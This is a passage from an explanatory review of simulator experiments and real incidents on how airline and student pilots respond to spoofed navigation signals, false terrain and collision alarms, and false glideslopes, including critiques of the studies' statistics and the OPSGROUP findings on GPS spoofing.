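The attack drew attention away from the instruments for basic flying, such as speed and altitude. Unwarned pilots spent 35% of their looking time on these instruments under attack and 60% otherwise. A false warning reduced the share similarly, from 60% to 39%. This may be how the false warning led three pilots to turn at the wrong time, since Gontar and colleagues note that some pilots already found it difficult to fly by hand with basic instruments. The three may instead have stopped trusting a correct reading.

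Where the falsely warned pilots looked is unclear. They spent 23% of their looking time on navigation, and by the paper's definition the remaining 38% should have gone to displays of the engines and other systems, which would make sense after a warning about compromised systems. But Gontar and colleagues conclude that warnings and attacks left pilots with little attention for those displays.

The experimenters assigned pilots at random, but the attacked group had far more flying experience, averaging 6,063 hours against the other group's 951. If experience helps pilots resist a false reading, the attack may be more harmful than the results suggest. But experienced pilots may also be less used to flying by hand, which would have made this task harder for them. The imbalance affects every comparison between the groups, including workload, trust and gaze, but not comparisons of the same pilots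 with and without a warning.

Those comparisons have a different weakness, because the attacked pilots saw the needle swing on both test flights. A pilot who had already turned early once, or had heard about a possible attack, would probably be more suspicious of the next swing. Gontar and colleagues do not separately report what each pilot decided on the first encounter.

### How people recognise a deception

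To explain why a false reading is hard to recognise, Gontar and colleagues use a model of how people detect deception on the internet. It has four steps:

1. **Activation.** Something contradicts what the person expects, such as a needle that swings on an approach where it should stay still.
2. **Generating hypotheses.** The person thinks of possible explanations. The aircraft may have overshot the beacon, the needle may have failed, or someone may have falsified the signal.
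3. **Evaluating hypotheses.** The person tests each explanation against a criterion. For example, if another beacon places the aircraft well short of MDF, it cannot have overshot.
4. **Overall assessment.** The person combines the explanations that survive and judges whether the information is deceptive.

Gontar and colleagues consider the second step the most important, because a person who never thinks of an attack cannot conclude that one is happening. The original research on the model suggests that the third step matters more. Grazioli (2004), in *Where did they go wrong?*, sent 80 business students to either a genuine commercial website or a copy with six deceptive changes, such as forged praise from authoritative sources. Prompting the students to consider deception had only a weak effect on whether they detected it. Those who detected it differed from those who missed it mainly in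 how well they evaluated the possibility that the site was deceptive.

In an earlier experiment with a similar result, Grazioli and Wang's *Looking Without Seeing* (2001) found that consumers took in the clues that a website might be deceptive but could not evaluate and combine them well enough to reach the right conclusion. They failed at a later stage than the students in the study by Manzey and colleagues who looked without noticing.

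Professional experience with a type of document does not guarantee that people will detect deception in it either. Johnson et al. (2001), in *Detecting deception*, gave 24 partners in international accounting firms four cases describing real companies that had committed financial fraud. Many of the auditors missed the manipulations, but a few consistently caught them. Johnson et al. attribute that success to interpreting inconsistencies by considering what the company's managers might be trying to achieve. To test this explanation, they built a computer model that used the same approach, and it detected the frauds. When they added errors like those the auditors had made, the model's results matched 84 of the 96 judgements.

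These results could explain why a vague warning did not clearly improve pilots' decisions. The controller raised the possibility of an attack but gave them no way to check for one. The pilots already knew how to find their position from other beacons, but they had little time. At 180 knots, a plausible approach speed, an aircraft covers the 4.2 miles between the false swing and the correct turning point in 84 seconds. The comparison with auditors and shoppers is indirect, since neither group had to fly an aircraft while making decisions.

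### Student pilots and a map that stayed correct

Durieux, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment*, tested 30 student pilots at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University in Florida. Seven were beginners without a licence, 14 had a private licence and 9 had a commercial licence or an instructor rating. They flew a simulated Cessna 172, a small single-engine aircraft with two main screens, one for speed, altitude and other flight data and one for a moving map. The researchers used scripts to falsify some of the readings on three flights.

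| Flight | What the researchers falsified | What could expose the error |
|---|---|---|
| Naples to Fort Myers, about 15 minutes | Distance, time and track to the next point on the route, leading the pilot to a different airport | The true position on the moving map |
| Approach to Tampa in poor weather, about 10 minutes | A speed that was too high, and a track leading to the parallel runway | A separate airspeed instrument and the engine readings |
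| Take-off from Daytona Beach, about 5 minutes | A speed that dropped to 60 knots and then to zero | A separate airspeed instrument and signs that the engine was running normally |

On the flight to Fort Myers, the correct track and the track to the wrong airport differed by only 9 degrees, so the false instruction would not have looked absurd. But the researchers could not falsify the map in the simulator, so a student who compared the two screens could see the aircraft leaving the planned route.

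A real spoofing attack could also falsify the map, which would remove that check. Durieux and colleagues acknowledge that the correct map limited the number of mistakes. The flight therefore tests whether pilots use an accurate source on the next screen, which is easier than questioning two screens that agree.

Durieux and colleagues counted a flight as a success if the student interpreted the situation correctly or was not deceived. A student who habitually steered by the map could stay on route and reach the right airport without noticing that the distance and track on the other screen were wrong.

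### Experience, outcomes and the first explanation

Beginners took an average of 52 seconds to respond to the false data, intermediate students 47 and advanced students 42. Any reaction to an anomaly counted as a response, even if the student didn't suspect GPS.

Durieux and colleagues report that experience had a significant effect on these times, but their test appears to be wrong. They give a test statistic of 221.90 and a significance threshold of 7.71. For 30 pilots in three groups, the threshold should be about 3.35. A threshold of 7.71 fits a comparison of two groups of three numbers. If one group is the experience levels 1, 2 and 3, and the other is the three average times, the statistic is 221.90. The researchers therefore seem to have compared the group labels with the average times in seconds, which doesn't test whether experience affected the times.

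The more experienced students may still have been faster. But the paper gives only average times, and a difference of 10 seconds between seven beginners and nine advanced students could easily be due to chance if individual times varied a lot.

The researchers classed each outcome as a success, a failure if the false data misled the student, or a danger if the student lost control of the situation, for example by flying dangerously low, risking a stall or diving steeply to regain speed. Outcomes differed significantly by experience (p = 0.005), and Durieux and colleagues conclude that experience affects how well pilots manage spoofing. They do not publish the number of outcomes in each category, so readers cannot tell how often the students failed or how large the difference was. They also totalled the outcomes over all three flights. If the test treated these as separate results, it counted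 each student several times and overstated the strength of the evidence.

All of the students appeared to assume at first that a radio or navigation instrument had failed, even though they had answered a questionnaire before the flights about their trust in GPS and their understanding of its risks. More experienced students were more likely to make radio contact when they were unsure. In real life that could provide an independent check, because a controller may see that the aircraft is off its route, but the experiment did not include air traffic control.

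The students on the Tampa and Daytona flights are harder to judge because the researchers falsified indicated airspeed. In a real aircraft, this reading comes from an external sensor that measures the pressure of the air flowing past, while GPS measures speed over the ground. Spoofing the GPS signal would therefore not make the airspeed indicator rise or drop to zero.

On these two flights, the researchers' definition of failure included believing that the airspeed indicator had failed and starting the wrong procedure while ignoring correct readings elsewhere. But if the airspeed reading drops to zero while the engine sounds normal, a broken or blocked sensor is a very good explanation, and a student who understood the aircraft well would probably think of it sooner than one who did not. Ignoring the separate airspeed instrument would still be a mistake, whatever the student thought had caused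 the problem.

The findings on psychological biases are weaker still. One researcher watched the students and recorded whether each showed signs of biases such as overconfidence or confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. Signs of confirmation bias were about equally common at all levels of experience, while signs of overconfidence were more common among less experienced students. Nobody had validated these measures, and no second person checked the coding. Some of the signs also had simpler explanations. For example, a student who started an engine failure procedure may only have made the wrong diagnosis. Durieux and colleagues accept these limits and treat the codes as exploratory.

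Durieux and colleagues also measured attention by watching the students' eyes and using a stopwatch. Students spent an average of 71% of their looking time on the main flight data. In the Munich experiment, pilots who received neither an attack nor a warning spent about 60% of their looking time on those instruments, while unwarned pilots under attack spent 35%. Durieux and colleagues say their result agrees with the 60% figure, but they mistakenly attribute that figure to pilots under attack. The two studies therefore do not support each other on this point, though they used different displays and methods, so the difference does not show that the students reacted differently.

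### Noticing a problem and working out what is wrong

A needle that swings round or a speed that falls to zero is easy to notice. The attacked pilots at Munich reported a higher workload and less trust, and the students responded in less than a minute on average. These results are less informative about false data that change slowly and stay plausible, which a pilot may never notice. The flight to Fort Myers comes closest to that case, but the researchers did not report its results separately.

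Once pilots notice a problem, they have to work out which reading is false. At Munich, the needle swung as it ordinarily does when an aircraft passes the beacon, so a pilot could explain the swing without doubting any instrument. A pilot who also looked at the distance readout would have found a contradiction, but would still have needed further information, such as a bearing from another beacon, to decide whether the needle or the distance was wrong.

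Pilots do not always need to know why a reading is false. Gontar and colleagues report that their pilots did not consider a cyber-attack when working on the problem. Without a warning, four of the ten attacked pilots still turned at the right place. Some may have decided that the needle had failed, and others may have relied on the distance readout without thinking much about the needle. Any of them could fly the approach correctly by using a reliable source. Under the deception model they would have failed, because they never identified the attack, but they relied on the instruments appropriately.

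A wrong explanation is dangerous when it leads a pilot to act on something that is working. A student who sees the airspeed reading fall to zero and blames the engine may push the nose down or start an emergency procedure in an aircraft that is flying normally. If the student suspected the reading instead, they would check another instrument and most likely fly on safely.

Whether the pilot suspects spoofing or a broken instrument also matters when the attacker has falsified more than one reading. A pilot who suspects a single broken instrument will normally trust the others, and the checklist for that failure may direct the pilot to a display that uses the same false signal. Suspecting spoofing gives the pilot a reason to work out which instruments depend on GPS and use one that does not. The Munich experiment could not test this, because only one needle was false and a pilot who ignored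 it could rely on everything else.

Afterwards, the Munich pilots said they would have liked the controller to tell them which parts of the aircraft were affected and what the consequences might be. Gontar and colleagues recommend warnings that identify the affected system, indicate how certain the threat is and suggest what to do. For the false needle, such a warning would have named the beacon and told pilots to use a different one. This would have spared them much of the search for the false reading, but the experiment tested only the vague warning.

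## Airline pilots facing false alarms and false landing guidance

In the Munich and Florida experiments, no cockpit alarm sounded when the readings went wrong. An attacker can also set off an alarm when there is no danger, and pilots train to obey some alarms at once. Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020), in *A View from the Cockpit*, tested both kinds of attack on 30 airline pilots qualified to fly the Airbus A320. Two of the simulated attacks produced false alarms, one about terrain and one about other aircraft. Another showed a false path down to the runway without setting off an alarm.

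Each pilot flew alone on a desktop simulator that ran on two gaming computers. The pilots flew the same half-hour route four times in the same weather, once for practice and once with each of the three attacks. The experimenter pressed buttons when the pilot asked, acted as air traffic control and interviewed the pilot after each attack. The captains had a median of 19 years of commercial flying, and the most junior group had a median of 4.5 years.

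All the flights ended safely. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, but not which systems the researchers would attack or when. Smith and colleagues therefore expect that the pilots were more alert than usual and showed a "best case" reaction. That is plausible for noticing a problem, but pilots who expect fake alarms may also dismiss an alarm more readily than they would on an ordinary flight.

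All the pilots faced the attacks in the same order. The interview questions suggest that the false landing path came first, the collision alarms second and the terrain alarm last. If so, the pilots heard the terrain alarm soon after a flight full of false collision alarms, so their responses to it are weaker evidence of how a crew taken by surprise would react. Most of the pilots also felt limited by the simulator, mainly because they had no second pilot and the controls were not those of an Airbus.

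### A terrain alarm just before landing

The ground proximity warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is approaching the ground too fast. The part the researchers tested uses a radio altimeter, which bounces a radio signal off the ground and works out the aircraft's height from the echo. A pilot who hears "Terrain, terrain, pull up" normally climbs steeply. A crew who are certain of their position may carry on if the aircraft is less than 1,000 feet above the airport.

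The researchers triggered the alarm at about 500 feet on the first approach to Birmingham airport, and 250 feet higher on each further approach.

| Approach | Pilots | Broke off and climbed | Landed despite the alarm | Switched the system off and landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Second | 20 | 1 | 8 | 11 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 20 pilots who broke off the first approach started to climb at an average of 404 feet, within seconds of the alarm, and described the choice as automatic. Of the ten who landed, seven had identified the alarm as false, and five of those seven said they could ignore it because the weather was good. Three pilots said that in a real aircraft they would have climbed instead of landing.

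One false alarm changed how most pilots responded to the next. All 20 who flew a second approach had obeyed the alarm on the first, but only one obeyed it again. By then the others were sure of their position over fairly flat ground, and they were right to override the alarm. Obeying it the first time was also reasonable, because climbing is the safer choice when in doubt. But a steep climb at high power has its own risks, such as meeting other aircraft, and 14 of the 30 pilots thought the attack had made the flight less safe.

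The alarm was easier to check in the simulator than it might be in a real attack, because the display still showed the correct height from the radio altimeter. A false echo would probably change that height too, since the alarm and the display use the same altimeter. The pilot would then need to check the height against something else, such as the view outside or an altimeter that works by air pressure.

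Smith and colleagues give two figures for how many pilots switched the system off, 12 and 18. The correct figure is almost certainly 12, which matches the table of what pilots did. It also matches the interview, in which pilots who had switched the system off were asked whether they would turn it back on later in the flight. Twelve said no, and the question did not apply to the other 18.

### Commands to avoid aircraft that were not there

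The traffic collision avoidance system exchanges radio messages with nearby aircraft and predicts whether any will come too close. It first announces "traffic" so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft. If the two aircraft keep converging, their systems coordinate their avoidance maneuvers, and each crew hears a command, such as to climb or descend, that it must follow within seconds.

A pilot can leave the system on its full setting, limit it to traffic announcements, or put it on standby, which effectively switches it off. The researchers sent up to ten false aircraft towards each pilot during the flight. All but one of the pilots obeyed every command they received on the full setting. They obeyed an average of 4.5 commands before limiting the system to announcements. Those who then switched it off did so after an average of 2.8 more announcements.

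Of the 30 pilots, 26 reduced the system's sensitivity, and 11 of them ended the flight with it off. Of the four who left it fully on, three believed the commands were false but thought it too risky to turn the system down. The fourth did not know the simulator had that option.

Most of the pilots recognised that the other aircraft were false because the aircraft moved oddly, the controller could not see them, and the commands came far too often. In the slides that Smith and colleagues presented with the paper, one pilot reported fewer than ten real commands in 17 years of flying. Many of the pilots had taken in this contradicting information but went on obeying the commands because the rules required it. In Skitka's experiments, by contrast, people who made commission errors had mostly failed to look at the gauges.

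The rule makes sense because ignoring a real command is much worse than obeying a false one. If it were 10,000 times as bad, a pilot should obey whenever the chance of a real aircraft is above about 1 in 10,000. A pilot who is 99.9% sure that the command is false should therefore still obey, because the remaining 1 in 1,000 chance is ten times that threshold.

But obeying repeated false commands is also risky. A sudden climb or descent can injure people who are out of their seats, and it can bring the aircraft close enough to others to set off their alarms. Responding also distracts the pilot from the rest of the flight. Of the 30 pilots, 28 thought that this attack made the flight less safe, the highest number for any of the three attacks. Six made further manoeuvres to get away from the false traffic, and two turned back to the airport they had left. The pilots had no checklist for a collision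 system that gives false commands.

*Safety vs. Security* (Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes limiting the system to announcements as a fair balance. The pilot still hears about a real aircraft nearby and can look for it or ask the controller, but loses the coordinated command, which is the last protection against a collision if nobody sees the other aircraft in time. In cloud, the pilot could not tell a real aircraft from a false one by looking out of the window.

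Crews have also obeyed false commands on real flights. A letter from two members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) describes ten false commands to aircraft near Washington National Airport in the first week of March 2025, and three abandoned landings. The Washington Times (2025) reported that false alerts affected at least a dozen flights one morning, and quoted a pilot who "had to dive a little bit". According to the letter, the FAA traced the alerts to counter-drone equipment that the US Secret Service had operated outside agreed limits. Flying's *Secret Service Denies Involvement in False TCAS Alerts* reports that the agency denied testing such equipment on the day of the first alerts.

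These incidents support the finding that pilots obey at first. They provide little evidence of how pilots respond after repeated alarms, because the ten commands were spread over several aircraft and most crews would have received only one or two. Crews also had a strong reason to take any alert seriously, because a mid-air collision had killed 67 people near the same airport about a month earlier.

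### A false path to the runway

Airliners usually descend to a runway by following radio signals from an instrument landing system on the ground. The localiser signal shows whether the aircraft is left or right of the runway's centre line. The glideslope signal shows whether it is above or below the correct path, which normally descends at three degrees. The autopilot can follow both signals.

The researchers moved the end of the glideslope 2.05 kilometres further down the runway. The false path had the normal angle, so the aircraft descended at the usual rate and the cockpit display showed it exactly on course. But it was about 350 feet too high all the way down. A pilot who followed the signal to the ground might not have had enough runway left to stop.

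A constant error in height is hard to notice far from the runway. Ten miles before the proper touchdown point, an aircraft on a three-degree path should be at about 2,770 feet, but these pilots would have been at about 3,120. One mile out, they would have been at about 630 feet instead of 280, more than twice the correct height.

The pilots could see this error in a row of four lights beside the runway. Each light looks white from above a certain angle and red from below it. A pilot on the correct path sees two white and two red, while a pilot much too high sees four white. The lights are an independent check because a false radio signal cannot change their colour. They also require no calculation, and a pilot about to land will look towards the runway anyway.

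All 30 pilots noticed something was wrong, and 26 broke off the approach, at an average height of 930 feet. The other four could see the runway well enough to land, but they needed a steep correction to their descent that would not always be possible. The researchers had expected pilots to come out of the cloud at around 1,000 feet, so most seem to have acted soon after they could see the ground. Many said everything had seemed fine until the lights came into view.

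The lights therefore worked as a prompt as well as a check, but they came late. At a normal rate of descent, an aircraft at 930 feet is about 80 seconds from the ground. This is only a rough guide to how late the pilots acted, because the published averages are inconsistent. On the false path, an aircraft at 930 feet would still be about two miles from the proper touchdown point, but the paper's average distance is 1.1 miles. Smith and colleagues also describe two groups, one that broke off the approach early and one that waited until the aircraft was over the runway.

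Low cloud would delay or prevent the check. If the cloud base were at 200 feet, an aircraft on this false path would come out of the cloud about half a mile beyond the proper touchdown point, with the lights already behind it. Some pilots were more worried about a glideslope that ended before the runway. In poor visibility, that approach could look normal until the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

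A pilot in cloud can still check the landing guidance by comparing the aircraft's height with the correct height on the approach chart for that distance from the runway. The distance comes from a separate radio signal, and the height comes from the ordinary altimeter, which measures air pressure. In the simulator, this comparison would have shown from the start that the aircraft was about 350 feet too high. But the pilot has to remember to make it, and a smaller error could pass for normal variation.

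*ILS System Failure* (2002), a paper that New Zealand presented to ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes an incident on 29 July 2000. An Air New Zealand Boeing 767 with 176 people on board was approaching Faleolo in Samoa at night. Maintenance staff had accidentally left a faulty glideslope transmitter in use, and the monitor that should have shut it down was bypassed. The display showed the aircraft on the glideslope wherever it was, and no warning appeared. The crew broke off the approach at about 400 feet, some six miles from the runway, where they should have been at roughly 1,800 feet.

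The pilot flying noticed that the distance and height did not match. At about the same time, the other pilot, who was looking for the runway, realised the view was wrong. On the second approach the display again falsely showed them on the glideslope, but they flew by distance and height, which were reliable, and landed.

The crew in Samoa still took until 400 feet to do so. The aviation journalist David Learmount writes that the autopilot's sudden capture of the glideslope surprised them, but they carried on because they trusted the landing system more than any other source. The pilots in the experiment flew alone, so they could not have one person fly while the other looked outside, and they may have found the false glideslope later than a full crew would. On the other hand, the crew in Samoa had no reason to expect a test.

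### Choosing another way to land

After breaking off the approach, the 26 pilots had to decide how much of the landing system they could still trust. They chose five different methods.

| Method | Pilots | What guides the aircraft | What it shares with the false glideslope |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS approach | 9 | Satellite signals | Nothing in this attack, though an attacker can also spoof GPS |
| Localiser and distance | 8 | The landing system's left-right signal, plus distance and height | The same landing system, but a different signal |
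| Visual approach | 6 | The view outside | Nothing |
| Radar approach | 2 | A controller who watches the aircraft on radar and gives instructions | Nothing |
| Radio beacon | 1 | A separate beacon on the ground | Nothing in this attack |

The eight pilots who kept using the localiser had concluded that only the glideslope was wrong. They were right, but an attacker could have falsified the localiser too.

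Keeping the localiser was also the right choice in an incident at Sydney in September 2025. The UK Flight Safety Committee's *Boeing 767 Glideslope Interference Incident* explains that two large taxiing aircraft had disturbed the glideslope signal. The approaching Boeing 767 began to descend too fast, and air traffic control received a low-altitude warning. The crew broke off the approach, flew a second one using only the localiser and landed safely.

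Eleven pilots in the experiment chose a GPS or radar approach because they could not tell exactly what was wrong. Smith and colleagues consider it safest to stop using the landing system altogether. As at Munich, a pilot can then fly safely without knowing what is wrong. But GPS helps only if the attacker has not tampered with it too, and a radar approach takes up much of a controller's time. Not every airport offers every method, and an aircraft short of fuel may have enough for only one more attempt.

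Some pilots realised that the fault was on the ground and still trusted the aircraft, but pilots at Munich reported less trust in the aircraft's systems after an attack on a ground beacon. Of the 26 pilots who broke off the first approach with the false glideslope, 25 would not have used the glideslope later in the flight. That was sensible while the false signal remained, and they still had other ways to land.

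### From obeying a false alarm to missing a real one

Abandoning an alarm can be more dangerous than abandoning a glideslope, because the pilot may have no substitute for the alarm. A crew may obey a false alarm and make an unnecessary manoeuvre. After several false alarms, the crew may instead ignore the alarm or switch it off, and then have no warning of a real danger. One of the pilots described the repeated collision alarms as "crying wolf".

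Pilots can have good reason to distrust an alarm and still be harmed by that distrust. In a hypothetical case, an aircraft is in danger of hitting terrain on 1 approach in 100,000, and the alarm always sounds when it is. If the alarm also sounds falsely on 1 approach in 100,000, about half of all alarms are real. If an attacker sets it off on every approach, an alarm means only a 1 in 100,000 chance of danger, the same as before it sounded. Ignoring it then makes sense unless something else suggests danger. But once the attack stops, about half of the alarms are real again, and a pilot who doesn't know it has stopped may ignore a real one.

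Pilots also give up more protection the longer they leave a system off or turned down. The pilots who switched off the terrain alarm were about to land, so they went without it for only a minute or two. Those who turned down the collision system left it that way for much of the flight, and 22 of the 26 said they would not turn it back up later. The experiment shows that pilots switch off or turn down these systems, but it doesn't show how often they would then miss a real danger, because no real aircraft or mountain appeared after the false ones.

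*Circle of Confusion* (Lacagnina, 2013) summarises the official investigation of a crash in Indonesia on 9 May 2012, in which the captain wrongly dismissed a terrain alarm. A Sukhoi Superjet was on a demonstration flight near Jakarta when its terrain warning system sounded. The captain switched the system off and suggested that the database might be at fault. The aircraft hit Mount Salak 38 seconds after the first warning, killing all 45 people on board. Simulations indicated that the crew might have avoided the mountain if they had reacted within 24 seconds of that warning.

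The investigators did not blame earlier false alarms, so the crash is not evidence of the crying-wolf effect. But it casts doubt on the reason pilots in the experiment gave for switching the system off, that they knew where they were. The captain also seems to have thought the area was flat. Minutes earlier, the aircraft had been pointing towards the sea, and its terrain display had probably shown no high ground. Low cloud covered much of the area, so the crew could not easily correct the mistake by looking outside.

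Pilots who switch off the terrain alarm after earlier false alarms also lose a check on the glideslope, so they would have to notice a false one themselves. In February 1999, an Air France Boeing 777 approaching Rio de Janeiro received a false glideslope of the same kind as the one in Samoa. Learmount reports that the aircraft could have hit the ground about four nautical miles short of the runway if the terrain warning had not alerted the crew.

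Pilots can also lose trust in terrain and collision alarms at the same time, because both use the radio altimeter. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2026) restricts aircraft whose altimeters cannot tolerate interference from 5G phone networks in Canada. One stated reason is that altimeter errors could lead to "flightcrew desensitization to warnings". This can happen without an attack, but GPS spoofing has also caused false terrain warnings on real flights.

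### Training that does not teach distrust

After the flights, 28 of the 30 pilots said simulator training for cyber attacks would be valuable. They may have been more positive because they were talking to the experimenter who had just run the session, and the study did not test whether practice improved later decisions. Some pilots also warned of negative training, meaning practice that teaches pilots to ignore or distrust systems they need.

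That concern is reasonable because pilots rarely receive real collision commands. The pilot who had received fewer than ten in 17 years could have faced as many false ones in a single half-hour flight. If a course contains only false alarms, ignoring them is always right, and a pilot may learn to ignore them without checking anything.

Smith and colleagues recommend combining simulated attacks with an honest discussion of how likely real attacks are and how they differ from ordinary faults. In AIN's *Pilots Ill-equipped for Cockpit Cyberattacks, Says Oxford Team*, a trade press report, Smith argues that pilots should handle an attack much like a fault, and that training can extend the procedures they already know. A course could also mix real and false alarms in the same session, so that pilots have to tell them apart by looking outside, asking the controller or checking another instrument.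 Instructors would then need to count both how often pilots dismiss real alarms and how often they obey false ones.

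## GPS spoofing of aircraft in service

In the simulator experiments, the researchers chose which readings to falsify and left other sources correct. In a real aircraft, a false GPS signal affects every system that uses the receiver's data. To check a suspect position, a pilot has to know which instruments depend on GPS, and that isn't always clear in the cockpit.

The most detailed account is OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024). OPSGROUP is an organisation for people who work in international flight operations. Its six-week project involved 950 pilots, controllers, engineers and officials. The workgroup concluded that military units cause almost all the spoofing that affects airliners. These units transmit false signals near conflict zones to confuse drones and missiles, and passing aircraft pick them up. The workgroup found no direct attacks on civil aircraft,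 and CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), a guide for air traffic services, also describes civil flights as affected but not targeted. Most of the false data that crews have met in service was therefore not designed to fool them.

### How one false signal spreads

Jamming often precedes spoofing. A receiver that is tracking satellites could reject a sudden jump in position of 60 to 200 nautical miles, but one that has lost them searches again with no recent position to compare with the new one, so it accepts the false signal. The receiver's built-in integrity test is little help because it checks for one satellite signal that is inconsistent with the others, and a spoofer can imitate all of them consistently.

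The receiver passes the false position, altitude, time and date to other equipment. OPSGROUP counts at least 16 aircraft systems that use GPS, including these:

| System | What it takes from GPS | Possible effect of spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Flight management computer | Position | The map is wrong and the autopilot may turn off the route |
| Clock | Time and date | Text messages between crew and controllers may fail because their time stamps are wrong |
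| Enhanced terrain warning | Position and altitude | False warnings, often much later in the flight |
| Hybrid inertial system | Position corrections | The backup position may follow the false one |
| Position broadcast (ADS-B) | Position | Controllers and other aircraft receive a false location |
| Some weather radars | Position, by way of the terrain system | Storms may not appear |

A false position can also make the flight management computer reject a correct source. The computer stores the locations of radio beacons and uses them to check whether a beacon's signal is plausible. If a beacon is 20 miles from the aircraft but 120 miles from the false position, the computer discards it as too distant. The computer also selects which beacons to tune based on its calculated position, so it may stop tuning the nearby ones. A pilot who tunes a nearby beacon by hand can still read the true distance.

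The inertial system should be the natural backup because it needs no outside signal. It measures the aircraft's accelerations and turns and adds them up from a known starting point, so its error grows with time. Many systems built since about 2010 also use GPS to correct that error, which makes them more accurate on a normal flight but allows spoofing to corrupt the corrected position. These systems also calculate an uncorrected position, which remains usable if the crew can select it. Even a fully separate inertial unit will be wrong if the crew sets its starting point from a false GPS position before take-off.

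The map, the hybrid inertial position and the broadcast position can all agree and still be wrong, because they share a source. A second GPS receiver adds little, since it may have accepted the same false signal.

Spoofing can still cause position errors after an aircraft leaves the affected area. A receiver stores data about each satellite's orbit, with a time stamp that determines when to replace them. If a spoofer supplies false orbits stamped several hours ahead, the receiver may keep them after it has returned to genuine signals. The position looks right at first, because the spoofer did not alter the data for the satellites then overhead. As other satellites rise above the horizon, the receiver combines their genuine signals with the false orbits, and the position gets worse. The OPSGROUP workgroup presents this as a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the jagged recorded track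 of a flight from Delhi to Newark on 1 August 2024, which had encountered spoofing early on.

### Which sources remain sound

Several sources do not depend on the satellite signal, but each has limits:

- **Ground beacons** give true bearings and distances, provided the aircraft is in range. Some spoofed areas have few of them.
- **Controllers' radar** measures where the aircraft is. A controller who sees only the aircraft's own position broadcast has the same false data as the crew.
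- **An uncorrected inertial position** drifts but does not follow the spoofed signal.
- **The basic ground proximity warning** relies on the radio altimeter, not GPS. It gives less notice of a mountain ahead than the enhanced system.
- **The view outside** is independent of GPS but depends on light and weather.

OPSGROUP advises crews to set a wristwatch from a reliable source before the flight, because a jump in the aircraft's clock can reveal spoofing before the map looks wrong.

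The workgroup also recommends placing a handheld GPS receiver low in the cockpit so that it receives signals only from satellites high in the sky, which may shield it from a transmitter on the ground. If its position differs from the one the aircraft's systems show, the pilot has good reason to suspect spoofing. A match is much weaker evidence that there is no spoofing, because both receivers use GPS and the shielding may not have worked.

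### What crews and controllers described

The workgroup combined controllers' reports, airline and crew safety reports, technical analysis and a survey. Of the 1,997 survey respondents, 96% were pilots and 74% had experienced spoofing. About 70% rated their concern about its effect on flight safety as very high or extreme, and 77% reported at least a moderate effect on workload.

These percentages describe only the respondents. People who had encountered spoofing had more reason to answer, and OPSGROUP warns against reading the 74% as the share of all crews affected. The survey is therefore more useful for showing what kinds of problem occur than how often they occur. OPSGROUP did not publish the answers to a question about whether spoofing had led to unsafe situations.

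Some crews described nearly landing on the wrong parallel runway after the map shifted. Others reported so many warning messages that they missed valid ones. In September 2023, one aircraft almost entered Iranian airspace without clearance.

The controllers' evidence is especially useful because they could see errors that crews missed. Around airports such as Larnaca, Beirut and Tel Aviv, they regularly saw departing aircraft follow the wrong track, sometimes towards restricted areas, often without the crew realising. Some of these cases may be omission errors, but the workgroup does not record whether each crew had a working beacon or another reliable navigation source available.

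According to figures from one control centre, its controllers filed 2,021 reports of jamming or spoofing from January to July 2024 and classified 595 as spoofing. In 382 cases, an aircraft needed headings from the controller because it could not navigate by itself. Controllers can therefore provide an independent check, but a limited one, because guiding several aircraft at once leaves them less time to watch the others.

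### Which display pilots trust

Pilots who notice that their sources disagree still have to choose which one to trust. *An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots about conflicts they had experienced over weather, traffic and navigation. Weather conflicts were the most common, typically between a certified system in the instrument panel and an uncertified app on a tablet.

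Most of the pilots trusted the certified system. They considered it accurate, reliable and up to date, and they knew more about where its information came from. They also acted on it because their training and the rules required them to, and because it indicated the more hazardous situation.

The habit of trusting certified displays over apps is sensible when an app is out of date or badly designed. Under spoofing, it could lead pilots to the wrong source, because the certified navigation display may be false while a shielded handheld receiver is right. A receiver can meet its certification standard and still accept a false signal. A false terrain warning is even harder to reject, because it comes from a certified system and indicates a greater danger.

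The survey is only indirect evidence about spoofing, because most of the conflicts concerned weather and the pilots were describing their own past decisions. Pilots in Mosier's study remembered fire indications that had never appeared, so a pilot's account of why they trusted a display may also be partly reconstructed.

### Terrain warnings that crews expect to be false

The workgroup's greatest safety concern was the enhanced terrain warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and altitude with a terrain database. Spoofing can leave a false altitude in the system's memory after the GPS receiver has recovered. The system may then sound a "pull up" warning at cruising height, or during an approach long after the aircraft has left the spoofed area. In some reports, the warnings continued until landing and the crew could not silence them.

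Crews now expect these warnings, and OPSGROUP reports that many treat terrain warnings with suspicion and react later. This is consistent with the simulator study by Smith and colleagues, in which most pilots obeyed the first false terrain alarm but not the second. According to the reports from service, crews also carry the suspicion from one flight to another. However, the workgroup gives no reaction times and no count of genuine warnings that crews ignored, so the size of the effect is unknown.

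Obeying a false terrain warning at cruising height carries the risks of any sudden climb, and it can also slow the aircraft enough to risk a stall. The control centre that supplied figures recorded 36 terrain warnings and eight climbs that crews had not coordinated with controllers.

Crews deal with the problem in several ways:

1. They switch off the enhanced function while cruising, if their airline's procedures allow it. The basic warning still works, but the crew must remember to restore the enhanced one.
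2. They restart the terrain computer by pulling its circuit breaker. Operators who do this told the workgroup that they had seen no more false warnings later in the flight, although that evidence is anecdotal and some crews do it without official approval.
3. They agree before an approach which warnings they will obey. The workgroup's advice is to obey a basic warning at once, because GPS spoofing does not affect it.

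The third method comes closest to appropriate reliance, because the pilot distinguishes a suspect source from a sound one instead of discounting every alarm. This may be difficult under pressure, since warnings from either source can be instructions to pull up.

OPSGROUP also recommends changing the standard response to give pilots a short time, perhaps five seconds, to judge a warning before they act. In that time, a pilot could confirm that the aircraft is at cruising altitude or that the ground ahead is clearly visible. In cloud near mountains, a pilot might lose time and learn nothing from the pause. The Sukhoi crew near Jakarta would have had time for a short pause, but other crews may have less.

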